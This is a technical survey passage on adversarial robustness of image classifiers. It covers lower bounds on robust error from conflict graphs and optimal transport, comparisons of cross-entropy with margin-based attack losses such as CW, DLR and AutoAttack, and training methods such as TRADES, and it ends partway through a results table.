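In the three-example graph, the largest weighted sum is 2/3, reached when A has value 0 and B and C have value 1. The lowest robust error is therefore 1/3.

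With two classes, the maximum is always attained with every q_v equal to 0 or 1, so a classifier that never randomises can reach it. The examples this classifier gets right form an independent set, meaning that no edge joins any two of them. The lowest robust error is one minus the weight of the heaviest independent set. If all examples have equal weight, this error also equals the largest number of edges that share no vertex, divided by the number of examples. Any classifier gets at least one of the two examples on each such edge wrong.

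Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, had already found this minimum by another route. Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Here, moving probability from a positive example to a negative one is free if the two conflict and costs 1 per unit otherwise. If C is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one class's distribution into the other's, and the classes are equally common, then

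$$\text{lowest robust error} = \frac{1 - C}{2}$$

With no conflicts, C is 1 and the lowest error is zero. If the plan can pair off all the probability between conflicting examples, C is 0 and no classifier can beat guessing. This formula also covers continuous distributions, which have no finite graph. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport. For attacks limited by distance, it derives explicit bounds from the geometry of high-dimensional data.

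### Both losses can have the same minimiser

Bhagoji and colleagues point out that thresholding the probabilities that minimise the robust cross-entropy at 1/2 gives a classifier with the lowest robust error. In the three-example graph, B and C have probabilities above 1/2 and A does not, so the adversary can cause an error only on A. If some optimal probabilities are exactly 1/2, the classifier must resolve all these ties in favour of the same class.

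This fits the negative results on adversarial consistency, where the failures came from sequences of classifiers with scores close to a tie. The objective is strictly convex, so the optimal values of q_v are unique. Any sequence of classifiers that approaches the minimum loss must approach these values, and if none of the values is exactly 1/2, the robust error must reach its minimum too. For the three examples, every classifier with a robust cross-entropy below 0.693 has a robust error of exactly 1/3. The ln 2 bound alone would allow a robust error of up to 92% at a loss of 0.637.

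When the conflicting classes are almost equal in size, a classifier can have a high robust error even if its loss exceeds the minimum by a much smaller amount. Suppose each of 10 positive examples conflicts with each of 11 negative ones. The optimal probabilities are 10/21 for the positive class and 11/21 for the negative class, the lowest robust cross-entropy is 0.692, and the lowest robust error is 48%. A classifier that gives both classes a probability of 1/2 everywhere has a loss only 0.001 higher, but its robust error is 100% if ties count as errors.

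### A recursive algorithm

A general-purpose convex solver took about 13 hours on the full two-class CIFAR-10 problem. Bhagoji and colleagues report that their own algorithm, OptProb, is about 1,000 times faster. It works as follows:

1. Guess that all positive examples share one optimal probability and all negative examples share another, equal to the two classes' shares of the data.
2. Rescale the weights so that both classes have the same total, and find the heaviest independent set.
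3. If this set is no heavier than a whole class, the guess is correct.
4. Otherwise, the guess is too low for examples in the set and too high for the rest. Put the positives inside the set with the negatives outside it, put the remaining examples in a second group, and return to step 1 for each group.

Suppose we add a fourth example to the three-example graph, a positive D that conflicts with nothing. The classes are now the same size, so the first guess is 1/2 for every example. The heaviest independent set, made up of B, C and D, outweighs either class, so the algorithm puts D in its own group, with probability 1. The other group is the original graph, where the next guess of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B and C is correct.

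Step 2 is a maximum-flow problem, for which fast methods exist. In the worst case, each split removes only one example, so there can be as many rounds as examples. The algorithm took tens of seconds on the standard image datasets.

### Gaussian data, and samples against populations

The minimum also has an exact form when the classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The adversary may add any perturbation from a convex, symmetric set, such as an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the best attack shifts each class as a block towards the other, moving positive examples by −z\* and negative examples by z\*. Here z\* is the allowed perturbation that minimises (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z). The best classifier is linear:

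$$p_{+1}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + c)}}, \qquad w = 2\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z^*)$$

where c is the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative examples. The paper's main text gives the exponent the wrong sign, but the proof in its appendix has it right.

In one dimension, with μ = 1, unit variance and equally common classes, the minima are as follows:

| Adversary's radius | Means after the attack | Lowest robust cross-entropy | Lowest robust error |
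|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 0.356 | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | ±0.5 | 0.582 | 30.9% |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |

When the classes are equally common, the same linear boundary minimises both losses, though this boundary can change with the adversary's radius ε. The 2019 paper by Bhagoji and colleagues gives the example of an ℓ∞ adversary and independent features of equal variance. The adversary can erase any feature whose class means are within ε of zero, so the best robust classifier ignores that feature, even if it would help without an adversary.

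Bhagoji and colleagues also used Gaussian data to compare the minimum robust cross-entropy for a finite sample with the minimum for the whole population. In samples from two 100-dimensional Gaussians, the perturbation sets of the points did not overlap at small radii, so a classifier could fit the sample with no loss even though the two populations overlapped. Points in high dimensions tend to be far apart, so the adversary needs a larger radius to make their perturbation sets overlap. In two dimensions, the sample and population minimums differed only slightly.

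Images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a minimum calculated from a few thousand images may be much lower than the minimum for all images of that kind.

### The minimum on image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the algorithm to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used an ℓ2 adversary and 5,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in every dataset. In the usual numbering, these classes are cats and horses in CIFAR-10, and dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST.

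The lowest robust cross-entropy was zero up to a radius of about 3.0 on MNIST and about 4.0 on CIFAR-10. A minimum of zero means that the graph has no edges, so the closest images of different classes are about 6 apart on MNIST and 8 apart on CIFAR-10. At larger radii, the minimum rises towards 0.693, the loss of a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 1/2. It also rose with the number of images, as expected from the Gaussian experiment. Two other pairs of classes, 1 with 9 and 2 with 8, showed the same trends.

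These minima show where perfect robustness on the training set is impossible, but not whether a network can learn a robust classifier. A function that is correct within a separate ball around each of 10,000 images may be useless on other images.

### How close training comes to the minimum

The 2019 paper found a large gap between the robust error of trained networks and the lowest possible robust error. Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images per class and tested the networks with PGD on the same images. Adversarial training stopped converging at a radius of about 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 radius is less than half the radius at which conflicts first appeared in the later calculation.

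In their 2021 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues wanted to learn, among other things, whether using a surrogate loss alone explained this gap. They trained networks with ResNet-18, a standard image architecture, and estimated the networks' robust losses with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ordinary adversarial training came close to the lowest possible robust cross-entropy on the training data, but a gap remained at larger radii. TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's predictions under perturbation, did worse, although earlier work at smaller radii had found it more robust.

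Bhagoji and colleagues also tried training with soft labels. A "hard" label gives the true class a probability of 1, while a soft label uses the optimal probability from the conflict graph, so that the network is not trained to be certain about examples where certainty is impossible. In the three-example graph, however, the soft label for A would give the wrong class a probability of 2/3. To avoid training the network to make such errors, they clipped the labels, setting a minimum for the probability of the true class.

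The robust cross-entropies on Fashion-MNIST were as follows. The caption in the paper calls these figures accuracies, but they are losses.

| Radius and images | Trained with hard labels | Trained with clipped soft labels | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 4.6, training images | 0.349 | 0.326 | 0.305 |
| ε = 4.6, test images | 0.348 | 0.331 | not calculated |
| ε = 5.0, training images | 0.451 | 0.419 | 0.401 |
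| ε = 5.0, test images | 0.451 | 0.420 | not calculated |

Soft labels reduced the gap on the training data from 0.050 to 0.018 at ε = 5.0 and from 0.044 to 0.021 at ε = 4.6. They also lowered the robust error on MNIST at a range of radii.

The losses for trained networks are estimates made with AutoAttack, and one result suggests that they are too low. A larger network, ResNet-50, had a measured training loss of 0.387 at ε = 5.0, below the lowest possible value of 0.401, which no classifier can do on the same data. If both figures refer to the same images, AutoAttack underestimated the loss by at least 0.014. The true gaps for the other networks may therefore also be larger than those in the table, and the gap of 0.018 is weak evidence that soft-label training nearly reached the minimum.

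Changing the network gave mixed results. ResNet-101, which is larger than both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, had a training loss of 0.422, lower than ResNet-18's but higher than ResNet-50's. On MNIST at ε = 3.0, where the minimum is about zero, ResNet-18 reached a training loss of 0.106 with ordinary ReLU units and 0.103 with a variant called leaky ReLU. Three other activation functions gave losses between 0.704 and 13.0, all higher than the loss from giving both classes a probability of 1/2 on every image.

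### Whether the surrogate explains the gap

On all three datasets, the gap between the trained networks' loss and the lowest possible loss was far larger for the 0-1 loss than for cross-entropy. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that the surrogate contributes to the 0-1 gap but is not its only cause.

The second half of this conclusion is well supported. Training did not reach the lowest possible robust cross-entropy, so some of the difficulty is in minimising the surrogate. A stronger attack could only widen the measured gap.

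The evidence that the surrogate contributes is less direct. The cross-entropy gap and the 0-1 gap are on different scales, so comparing their sizes does not show how much each cause contributes. On a finite two-class dataset, a classifier that exactly minimized the robust cross-entropy would also have the lowest robust error, if it also resolved ties consistently. The 0-1 gap on the training data therefore exists because training stops short of that minimum or leaves ties unresolved. The surrogate can still widen this gap, because near a tie a tiny excess in cross-entropy can correspond to a large excess in errors. This is most likely at large radii, where many optimal probabilities are close to 1/2.

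On CIFAR-10, the problem at ε = 1.0 was instead poor generalisation. Both methods reached the minimum training loss of zero, but their test loss was about 1 and their robust accuracy on test images was just above 50%, hardly better than guessing between two classes. At ε = 2.0, robust test accuracy was below 50%. Bhagoji and colleagues describe these results as very far from the optimal loss of zero, but that optimum is for the training images. The lowest possible loss on the whole population of cats and horses is unknown.

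### More than two classes

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the calculation of the lowest robust error to any number of classes. With three or more classes, a conflict can involve more than two examples, so the conflict hypergraph also has hyperedges joining larger groups of examples, all from different classes, that the adversary can move to one common input. The correct-class probabilities in each hyperedge can add up to at most 1, and the lowest robust error is again one minus the largest weighted sum of these probabilities.

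Suppose three equally weighted examples come from three different classes, and every pair can be perturbed to a common input. If all three can also be perturbed to the same input, their probabilities of correct classification add up to at most 1, so the lowest robust error is 2/3. If only pairs can share an input, each example can have a probability of 1/2, and the lowest robust error is 1/2.

Only a randomised classifier can reach 1/2 in the second case. A deterministic classifier can protect only one of the three examples, so its robust error is at least 2/3. The two kinds of classifier have the same minimum robust error when there are only two classes. With more classes, finding the best deterministic classifier is NP-hard, and the exact minimum for randomised classifiers is only a lower bound on the robust error of a network's predicted classes.

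Ten classes with 5,000 images each have about 10³⁷ possible hyperedges, so Dai and colleagues calculated lower bounds using groups of at most two, three or four images, and an upper bound by constructing a large independent set. These bounds nearly met at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, the hypergraph had about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the lower bound.

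The gaps for trained networks were larger than with two classes. On three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), networks trained with TRADES could not get much below a robust error of 60%, compared with 67% for always predicting the same class, at a radius where the lowest possible error was close to zero. Ordinary adversarial training did worse than TRADES. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the best certified networks had a robust error of 60% at ε = 1.0 and 80% at ε = 2.0, while the lowest possible error on the training images was zero at both radii.

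Dai and colleagues did not calculate the lowest possible robust cross-entropy. Bhagoji and colleagues had noted in 2021 that the problem remains convex with several classes, although their fast algorithm no longer applies. In 2025, García Trillos and García Trillos used optimal transport to derive lower bounds for several classes and general losses, including cross-entropy. An earlier transport method by García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim covers the 0-1 loss for continuous and discrete data. Dai and colleagues point out that this method's theoretical bounds are exact, but that its algorithm only approximates them.

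The multi-class results give some evidence about the surrogate even without a calculated minimum. On robustly separable data, any classifier close enough to the lowest robust cross-entropy makes no errors under attack, so a network with a robust error of 60% on such training data is far from minimising robust cross-entropy. Dai and colleagues suggest that the networks may be unable to represent a good solution, or that training may fail to find one. Larger architectures improved results only slightly at small radii and not at all at larger ones.

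## Attack tests on trained networks, and what maximising cross-entropy misses

Researchers usually estimate a deep network's robust accuracy by running a search such as PGD on each test image and counting the images on which it finds no error. The estimate can be too high because the search can miss errors. Most searches try to raise the cross-entropy, but they may stop before reaching its maximum over N(x). Even if a search reaches the maximum, the network may classify that input correctly while misclassifying another input in N(x).

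### When the highest loss belongs to a correct prediction

With two classes, cross-entropy falls as the margin m rises, so an exact maximiser finds an error whenever N(x) contains one.

With more classes, the loss depends on every wrong class:

$$\ell_{CE}(x,y) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k(x) - z_y(x)}\Big)$$

The margin depends only on the largest wrong-class logit, whereas cross-entropy depends on all the logits. Cross-entropy can therefore be higher when several wrong-class logits are slightly below the true-class logit than when only one is slightly above it.

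With K classes, a correct prediction can have a loss just below ln K, while an error can have a loss close to ln 2, so a maximum loss between these values could come from a correct prediction or an error.

An error with a margin of −ln(K − 1) or less has a loss of at least ln K, which is higher than the loss of any correct prediction. An exact maximiser can therefore miss an error only if every error in N(x) has a margin above −ln(K − 1), which is −2.20 for ten classes and −6.91 for a thousand.

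Robey and colleagues give an example with K classes and a small shift in the probabilities. Take 10 classes and a shift of 0.01. On one input, the true class has probability 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight classes have 0.10 each. The prediction is correct, with a loss of −ln 0.11 = 2.207. On another input, the true class has probability 0.49, one rival has 0.51 and the rest have 0. The prediction is wrong, but the loss is only −ln 0.49 = 0.713. An attacker choosing between the two inputs to maximise cross-entropy would pick the one that is classified correctly. The paper calls these numbers logits but uses them as probabilities. If they were logits, the losses would be 2.29 and 1.93, and the attacker would make the same choice.

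### A linear classifier with a hidden error

An appendix to the same paper describes a complete classifier with this problem. It has two features and three classes, with logits

$$z_1 = -x_2, \qquad z_2 = -x_1, \qquad z_3 = x_1$$

The input is (0, −1), the true class is 1, and the adversary has an ℓ2 radius of 0.8.

| | Original input | Highest cross-entropy | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, −1) | (0, −0.2) | (0.566, −0.434) |
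| Logits | 1, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.434, −0.566, 0.566 |
| Margin | 1 | 0.2 | −0.131 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.551 | 0.970 | 0.920 |

Increasing x₂ lowers the true logit towards both wrong logits. Changing x₁ raises one wrong logit and lowers the other by the same amount, so the two effects nearly cancel in the cross-entropy. The adversary needs to change both features to cause an error, but the cross-entropy is highest when it uses its whole budget on x₂.

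The outcome of maximising cross-entropy also depends on the scale of the logits, although the predictions do not. If we double every logit, the cross-entropy is highest at about (0.476, −0.357), which the network misclassifies. At larger scales, the largest wrong-class term dominates the sum, and the maximiser approaches the input with the smallest margin. At very small scales, it approaches the input where the true logit is lowest relative to the average of all the logits, even if the largest wrong-class logit is no closer to the true logit there.

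### Attacking the margin directly

Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker should maximise the largest difference between a wrong logit and the true one:

$$\max_{x' \in N(x)} \; \max_{k \neq y} \; \big(z_k(x') - z_y(x')\big)$$

This quantity is the negative of the smallest margin in N(x). If it is positive, the input that attains it is an error. If it is negative, N(x) contains no error. The attacker can search separately for each of the K − 1 wrong classes and keep the best result. For the linear classifier above, the search for class 3 finds the error in the last column, and the search for class 2 finds its mirror image.

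The trainer still minimises cross-entropy at the input the attacker finds. Robey and colleagues call the method non-zero-sum because the attacker and trainer optimise different quantities. They credit *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) with finding that attacking each wrong class separately gives more accurate estimates of robustness. That paper's theory covered only linear functions, while the theory from Robey and colleagues covers any classifier.

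Robey and colleagues also describe a smoothed version that replaces the maximum over classes with a log-sum-exp. This is an upper bound on the largest margin difference, not a lower bound as they say, because the entropy term it adds is never negative. This matters because, at a temperature of 1, maximising the smoothed quantity over a single perturbation is the same as maximising cross-entropy. Their smoothed training algorithm avoids the problem by still searching for a separate perturbation for each class.

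Their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), runs the K − 1 searches with a standard gradient optimiser. They compared it with AutoAttack on nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 networks, with ε = 8/255. Accuracy under BETA ranged from 63.38% to 70.78%, which was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack. BETA used 30 steps and one start and was about five times faster than AutoAttack. However, APGD-T, an existing attack that also targets one wrong class at a time, did at least as well as BETA on all nine networks with the same number of steps. The results therefore support targeting individual classes more than they support BETA in particular.

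BETA also found more errors than PGD at the best checkpoint of a smaller network that Robey and colleagues trained with PGD. Accuracy there was 45.91% against 40 steps of PGD and 43.64% against 10 steps of BETA. BETA computes a gradient for each of nine wrong classes at every step, so its ten steps take more computation than PGD's forty. At the last checkpoint, PGD found more errors, with accuracy at 39.45% against PGD and 40.21% against BETA. BETA can miss errors that an exact margin maximiser would find, because it is still a gradient search.

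### What an exact maximum still guarantees

Robey and colleagues go too far in claiming that the usual surrogate "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of trained classifiers. They argue that the highest cross-entropy in N(x) may be large even when the input that attains it is classified correctly. But the ln 2 bound holds whichever input attains the maximum, so an exact robust cross-entropy below ln 2 on an example still rules out an error anywhere in N(x).

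They are right that a fall in robust cross-entropy does not guarantee fewer errors. If training changed a network's output from the first vector in their example to the second, the loss would drop from 2.207 to 0.713, but a correct prediction would become an error. Similarly, even if the network correctly classifies the perturbed input that exactly maximises cross-entropy, an attacker can't conclude that no allowed perturbation causes an error unless the loss at that input is below ln 2.

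Their method gives a tighter bound. Let x_m be the input in N(x) with the smallest margin. If N(x) contains an error, x_m is one, so

$$\tilde\ell_{01}(x,y) \;\le\; \frac{\ell_{CE}(x_m,y)}{\ln 2} \;\le\; \frac{\tilde\ell_{CE}(x,y)}{\ln 2}$$

For the linear classifier, the middle term is 1.33 and the right-hand term is 1.40. Training on x_m therefore minimises a smaller upper bound on the robust 0-1 loss, but the usual method also minimises an upper bound if its inner maximisation is exact.

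In practice, neither method reliably finds the exact maximum, so an error may still exist even if the loss under attack is below ln 2 or BETA fails to reduce a positive margin any further.

### Vanishing gradients

A cross-entropy attack can also fail because it has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient with respect to the input as

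$$\nabla_x \ell_{CE} = -(1-p_y)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \nabla_x z_k$$

When the network is very confident in the true class, 1 − p_y and the other classes' probabilities are close to zero, so the gradient is too. A small gradient does not weaken an ℓ∞ PGD attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. But if a pixel's gradient rounds to exactly zero, PGD leaves that pixel unchanged. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to 1 at a margin of about 17, and the other probabilities round to zero at a margin of about 103.

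The earlier classifier that chose among cat, dog and fox had logits of 2, 1 and 0 at the original input and 1, 2 and 0 at the worst input. Multiplying every logit by 200 leaves all its predictions unchanged. The margin at the original input is now 200, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD started there never moves. It returns a loss of zero, while the exact robust cross-entropy is 200.

Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant let the same attack find many more errors, although this doesn't change any of the network's predictions.

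Rescaling is an imperfect remedy, since very small logits make it easier for the cross-entropy maximum to miss an error. A better option is to attack a loss whose gradient does not vanish when the network is confident. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss is the negative of the margin:

$$\ell_{CW}(x,y) = \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x) - z_y(x)$$

Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, without probability factors that could shrink it. In exact arithmetic, its maximum over N(x) is also positive whenever N(x) contains an input with a negative margin.

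Mianjy and Arora instead reflect the surrogate about the origin. With two classes, this replaces ln(1 + e^(−m)) with −ln(1 + e^m), which is a lower bound on the 0-1 loss. Both functions fall as the margin m rises, so the same perturbations maximise both. But at a margin of 10, cross-entropy has a slope of about −0.00005, while the reflected version has a slope of almost −1. The reflected loss is steep on confident correct predictions, where the attacker needs a gradient, and flattens once the attack has caused a clear error.

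### The logit-ratio loss and AutoAttack

The CW loss still changes with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein note that extreme scaling could in principle hide its gradients too, and propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\ell_{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits, so the loss needs at least three classes. Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change the loss. It lies between −1 and 0 for a correct prediction and is positive when another class has a larger logit than the true one. In the cat example, the loss is −0.5 at the original input and 0.5 at the worst input, whatever the scale. For the linear classifier with the hidden error, it is −1 at the input with the highest cross-entropy and 0.116 at the error, so it correctly ranks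 the error higher.

Croce and Hein also changed the search, because PGD with a fixed step size often stops improving early and the best step size varies between networks. Their version, APGD, starts with steps of 2ε, which is long enough to cross the whole ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best input found so far.

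They tested both changes on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Loss that the attack maximises | Average accuracy under PGD with momentum | Average accuracy under APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average accuracy under APGD by 5.5 points, while switching from PGD to APGD lowered it by less than 2 points whichever loss was used. On individual networks, the CW loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. The averages include defences that hide their gradients, so they probably overstate the benefit of DLR for ordinary adversarially trained networks. For networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

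AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an example as robust only if all of them fail:

- APGD on the cross-entropy, with 100 steps.
- APGD on a targeted version of DLR, which tries nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also for nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks the reduction was more than 10%. One of its attacks, Square Attack, needs no gradients, so it can succeed against a network that seems robust only because its gradients are useless to an attacker. AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples, so its results are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

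### How many errors a cross-entropy attack misses

Le and colleagues compared several attacks on one ResNet-18 network for each of three datasets. They used ε = 4/255 for ImageNet and ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 84.59 | 65.45 | 52.92 |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 58.39 | 33.55 | 29.36 |
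| APGD on DLR | 57.61 | 28.85 | 27.34 |
| Minimum-margin attack | 56.01 | 27.90 | 25.66 |
| AutoAttack | 55.54 | 27.68 | 25.26 |

The cross-entropy attack missed errors that AutoAttack found on 2.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 5.9% of CIFAR-100 images and 4.1% of ImageNet images. On CIFAR-100, more than one in six of the images that survived the cross-entropy attack were not robust.

AutoAttack includes a cross-entropy attack, so it has an advantage over any single attack. But the minimum-margin attack, which directly targets the margin, closed more than four fifths of the gap on each dataset by itself. This suggests that the choice of objective accounts for much of the gap, although the minimum-margin attack also searches differently. On CIFAR-10, the minimum-margin attack took 2 minutes and AutoAttack took 104 minutes.

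The cross-entropy attack may have missed errors because it failed to find the highest loss, or because it found a higher loss at an input the network still classified correctly. The accuracies do not distinguish these explanations, but comparing the cross-entropy at the attack's final input with that at the misclassified input AutoAttack found would help. A higher loss at the misclassified input would mean that the search had failed to reach the maximum. If the loss there was lower, a better cross-entropy search might still miss the error.

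The DLR attack was usually, but not always, stronger than the cross-entropy attack. On five of six large robust CIFAR-10 networks, DLR lowered accuracy by about 2 points more, but on the sixth cross-entropy was stronger by 1.8 points. On four CIFAR-100 networks, DLR was stronger by 3.5 to 4.7 points. This larger gap is consistent with extra classes making cross-entropy more misleading, but the gap did not grow further on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. There, DLR was stronger by 2.0 points on the ResNet-18 and weaker by 0.8 points on a larger network.

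The errors an attack misses matter less for comparing networks if it misses a similar share on each. The cross-entropy attack ranked the six large CIFAR-10 networks in the same order as the minimum-margin attack did, while the DLR attack ranked one of them two places higher. On CIFAR-100, the cross-entropy attack reversed the order of two networks whose accuracies under the minimum-margin attack differed by only 0.5 points.

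### Ranking networks by the loss itself

These comparisons use cross-entropy to find errors and then count them. Ranking networks by their average robust cross-entropy is riskier, even when the inner maximisation is exact. The ranking theorem of Le and colleagues implies that any loss that varies among correct predictions of the same class can rank networks differently from robust error.

The main step of the proof compares a cautious classifier with a confident one. Suppose the cautious classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on every worst-case input. It makes no errors, and its robust cross-entropy is 0.511. The confident one gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on 90% of worst-case inputs and 0.1 on the rest. Its robust error is 10%, but its robust cross-entropy is lower, at 0.325. Any loss that decreases as confidence in correct predictions grows can favour the classifier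 with more errors, because the gains on many examples can outweigh a few errors. The theorem also holds without an adversary, so ordinary cross-entropy has the same limitation.

A second theorem shows how large the disagreement can be. For any positive radius, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that one has zero robust error and the other has a robust error as close to 100% as desired, yet the second has the lower robust cross-entropy. The theorem applies to any loss for which

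$$\text{lowest loss when correct} \;<\; \text{lowest loss when wrong} \;\le\; \text{highest loss when correct}$$

where "lowest" and "highest" include values that the loss approaches but never reaches. For cross-entropy, the three values are 0, ln 2 and ln K. With three or more classes, the robust error can even be exactly 100%. On data from a single class, a classifier that always returned the first vector from the ten-class example would have no errors and a loss of 2.207, while one that always returned the second would be wrong every time with a loss of 0.713.

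The CW and DLR losses also satisfy this condition. Exactly maximising either one for a fixed network finds an input where a wrong class scores higher than the true one, if such an input exists. But the average of the maximised loss over a dataset can still rank two networks in the wrong order.

Both theorems allow any function as a classifier, and their proofs use classifiers whose output changes abruptly at a single point. The theorems show that reversals are possible but do not estimate how often they occur among trained networks. To look for real cases, Le and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other pretrained networks. One of the eight had higher estimated robust accuracy than the ResNet-18 but also higher estimated robust cross-entropy.

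This reversal is weak evidence about the exact robust cross-entropies of the two networks, which could be in the opposite order. The search behind these estimates looks for the nearest misclassified input and then moves back towards the decision boundary, so it tends to record the cross-entropy just beyond the boundary, which may be far below the highest value in N(x). When the search finds no error within the radius, it uses the loss on the unaltered image.

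Le and colleagues also built a more extreme comparison for each of the eight pairs, using a dataset of one unaltered CIFAR-10 image. They chose each image so that one network misclassified it but had a lower cross-entropy than the other, which correctly classified the image and all the altered versions in its candidate set. The first network therefore had an estimated robust error of 100% and the second had zero. These cases confirm that real networks produce outputs in the range where cross-entropy is ambiguous. Because the researchers selected the images to show a conflict, they don't show how often average robust cross-entropy would mislead someone choosing between networks on a full test set.

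## Training experiments that compare robust cross-entropy with other losses

If robust cross-entropy is a poor surrogate for the robust 0-1 loss, networks trained on a better one should make fewer errors under attack. Researchers have tried several alternatives, mostly on CIFAR-10 against an ℓ∞ adversary that can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 (written 8/255). These experiments measure robust accuracy by attacking the networks, so the reported accuracies are upper bounds that a stronger attack could lower.

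### The first CIFAR-10 result

The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. The PGD-trained network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy and 46.8% against 30 steps on the margin-based CW loss.

Later tests changed this figure by only a point or two. Zhang and colleagues measured 47.04%, but each of their 20 PGD steps was less than half as long, so their attack was probably weaker. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered the figure to about 44%. Many other defences of the time did much worse. Zhang and colleagues list five that made a CIFAR-10 network's gradients useless to an attacker, and better attacks cut these defences' accuracy to between 0% and 15%.

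### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues derived their training method, TRADES, by splitting the robust error in two:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

An example x counts towards the clean error if the network misclassifies x, and towards the boundary error if the network classifies x correctly but misclassifies another point in N(x).

Robust error is the sum of clean error and boundary error, and reducing one can increase the other. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true label switches every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no clean error, but every input is within ε of a switch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

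With two classes and a score f(x), an ordinary surrogate φ takes care of the clean error. For the boundary error, Zhang and colleagues observe that if the adversary can reverse a correct prediction, some x′ in N(x) has a score of the opposite sign (or zero), so f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. Any surrogate that never rises with the margin and is at least 1 at zero is then at least 1 at this product, which gives

$$\text{boundary error} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

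for any λ > 0. For several classes, they replace both terms with cross-entropies and move λ outside the loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_{CE}(x,y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x' \in N(x)} \Big(-\sum_k p_k(x)\ln p_k(x')\Big)\Big]$$

The second term compares the network's output at x′ with its output at x. It does not use the true label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues call the extension to multiple classes a heuristic, but the ln 2 bound still holds if 1/λ is at least 1 and the maximum is computed exactly. If the network misclassifies x, the first term alone is at least ln 2. If it classifies x correctly but misclassifies some x′, let p be the true class's probability at x. The true class's probability at x′ is at most 1/2, so the second term is at least p ln 2. The total is therefore at least −ln p + p ln 2, which is never below ln 2.

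TRADES penalises harmless changes to the input as well as harmful ones. In the earlier example with cats, dogs and foxes, its second term is 0.833 if the input does not move and 1.253 at the worst input, (0.4, 0.6). The term also rises, to 1.100, when the adversary moves the input to (0.6, 0.4), even though this move raises the probability of the correct class from 0.665 to 0.909.

The theorem behind the method gives an upper bound on the difference between a classifier's robust error and the lowest possible clean error. In the example with alternating labels, that difference is at least 50 percentage points for every classifier, so the theorem cannot show that a classifier is close to the lowest robust error. Zhang and colleagues tested how tight the bound is on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 3, using the hinge loss and ε = 0.1. The two sides of the inequality differed by less than 0.007,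 but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice as large as the quantity it limits.

During training, TRADES cannot start its inner search at x, because the second term of its loss has zero gradient there. It starts from x plus a small random perturbation, then takes ten PGD steps. Zhang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 (a wide residual network with 34 layers, ten times the usual width) and evaluated it with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031, just under 8/255.

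| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
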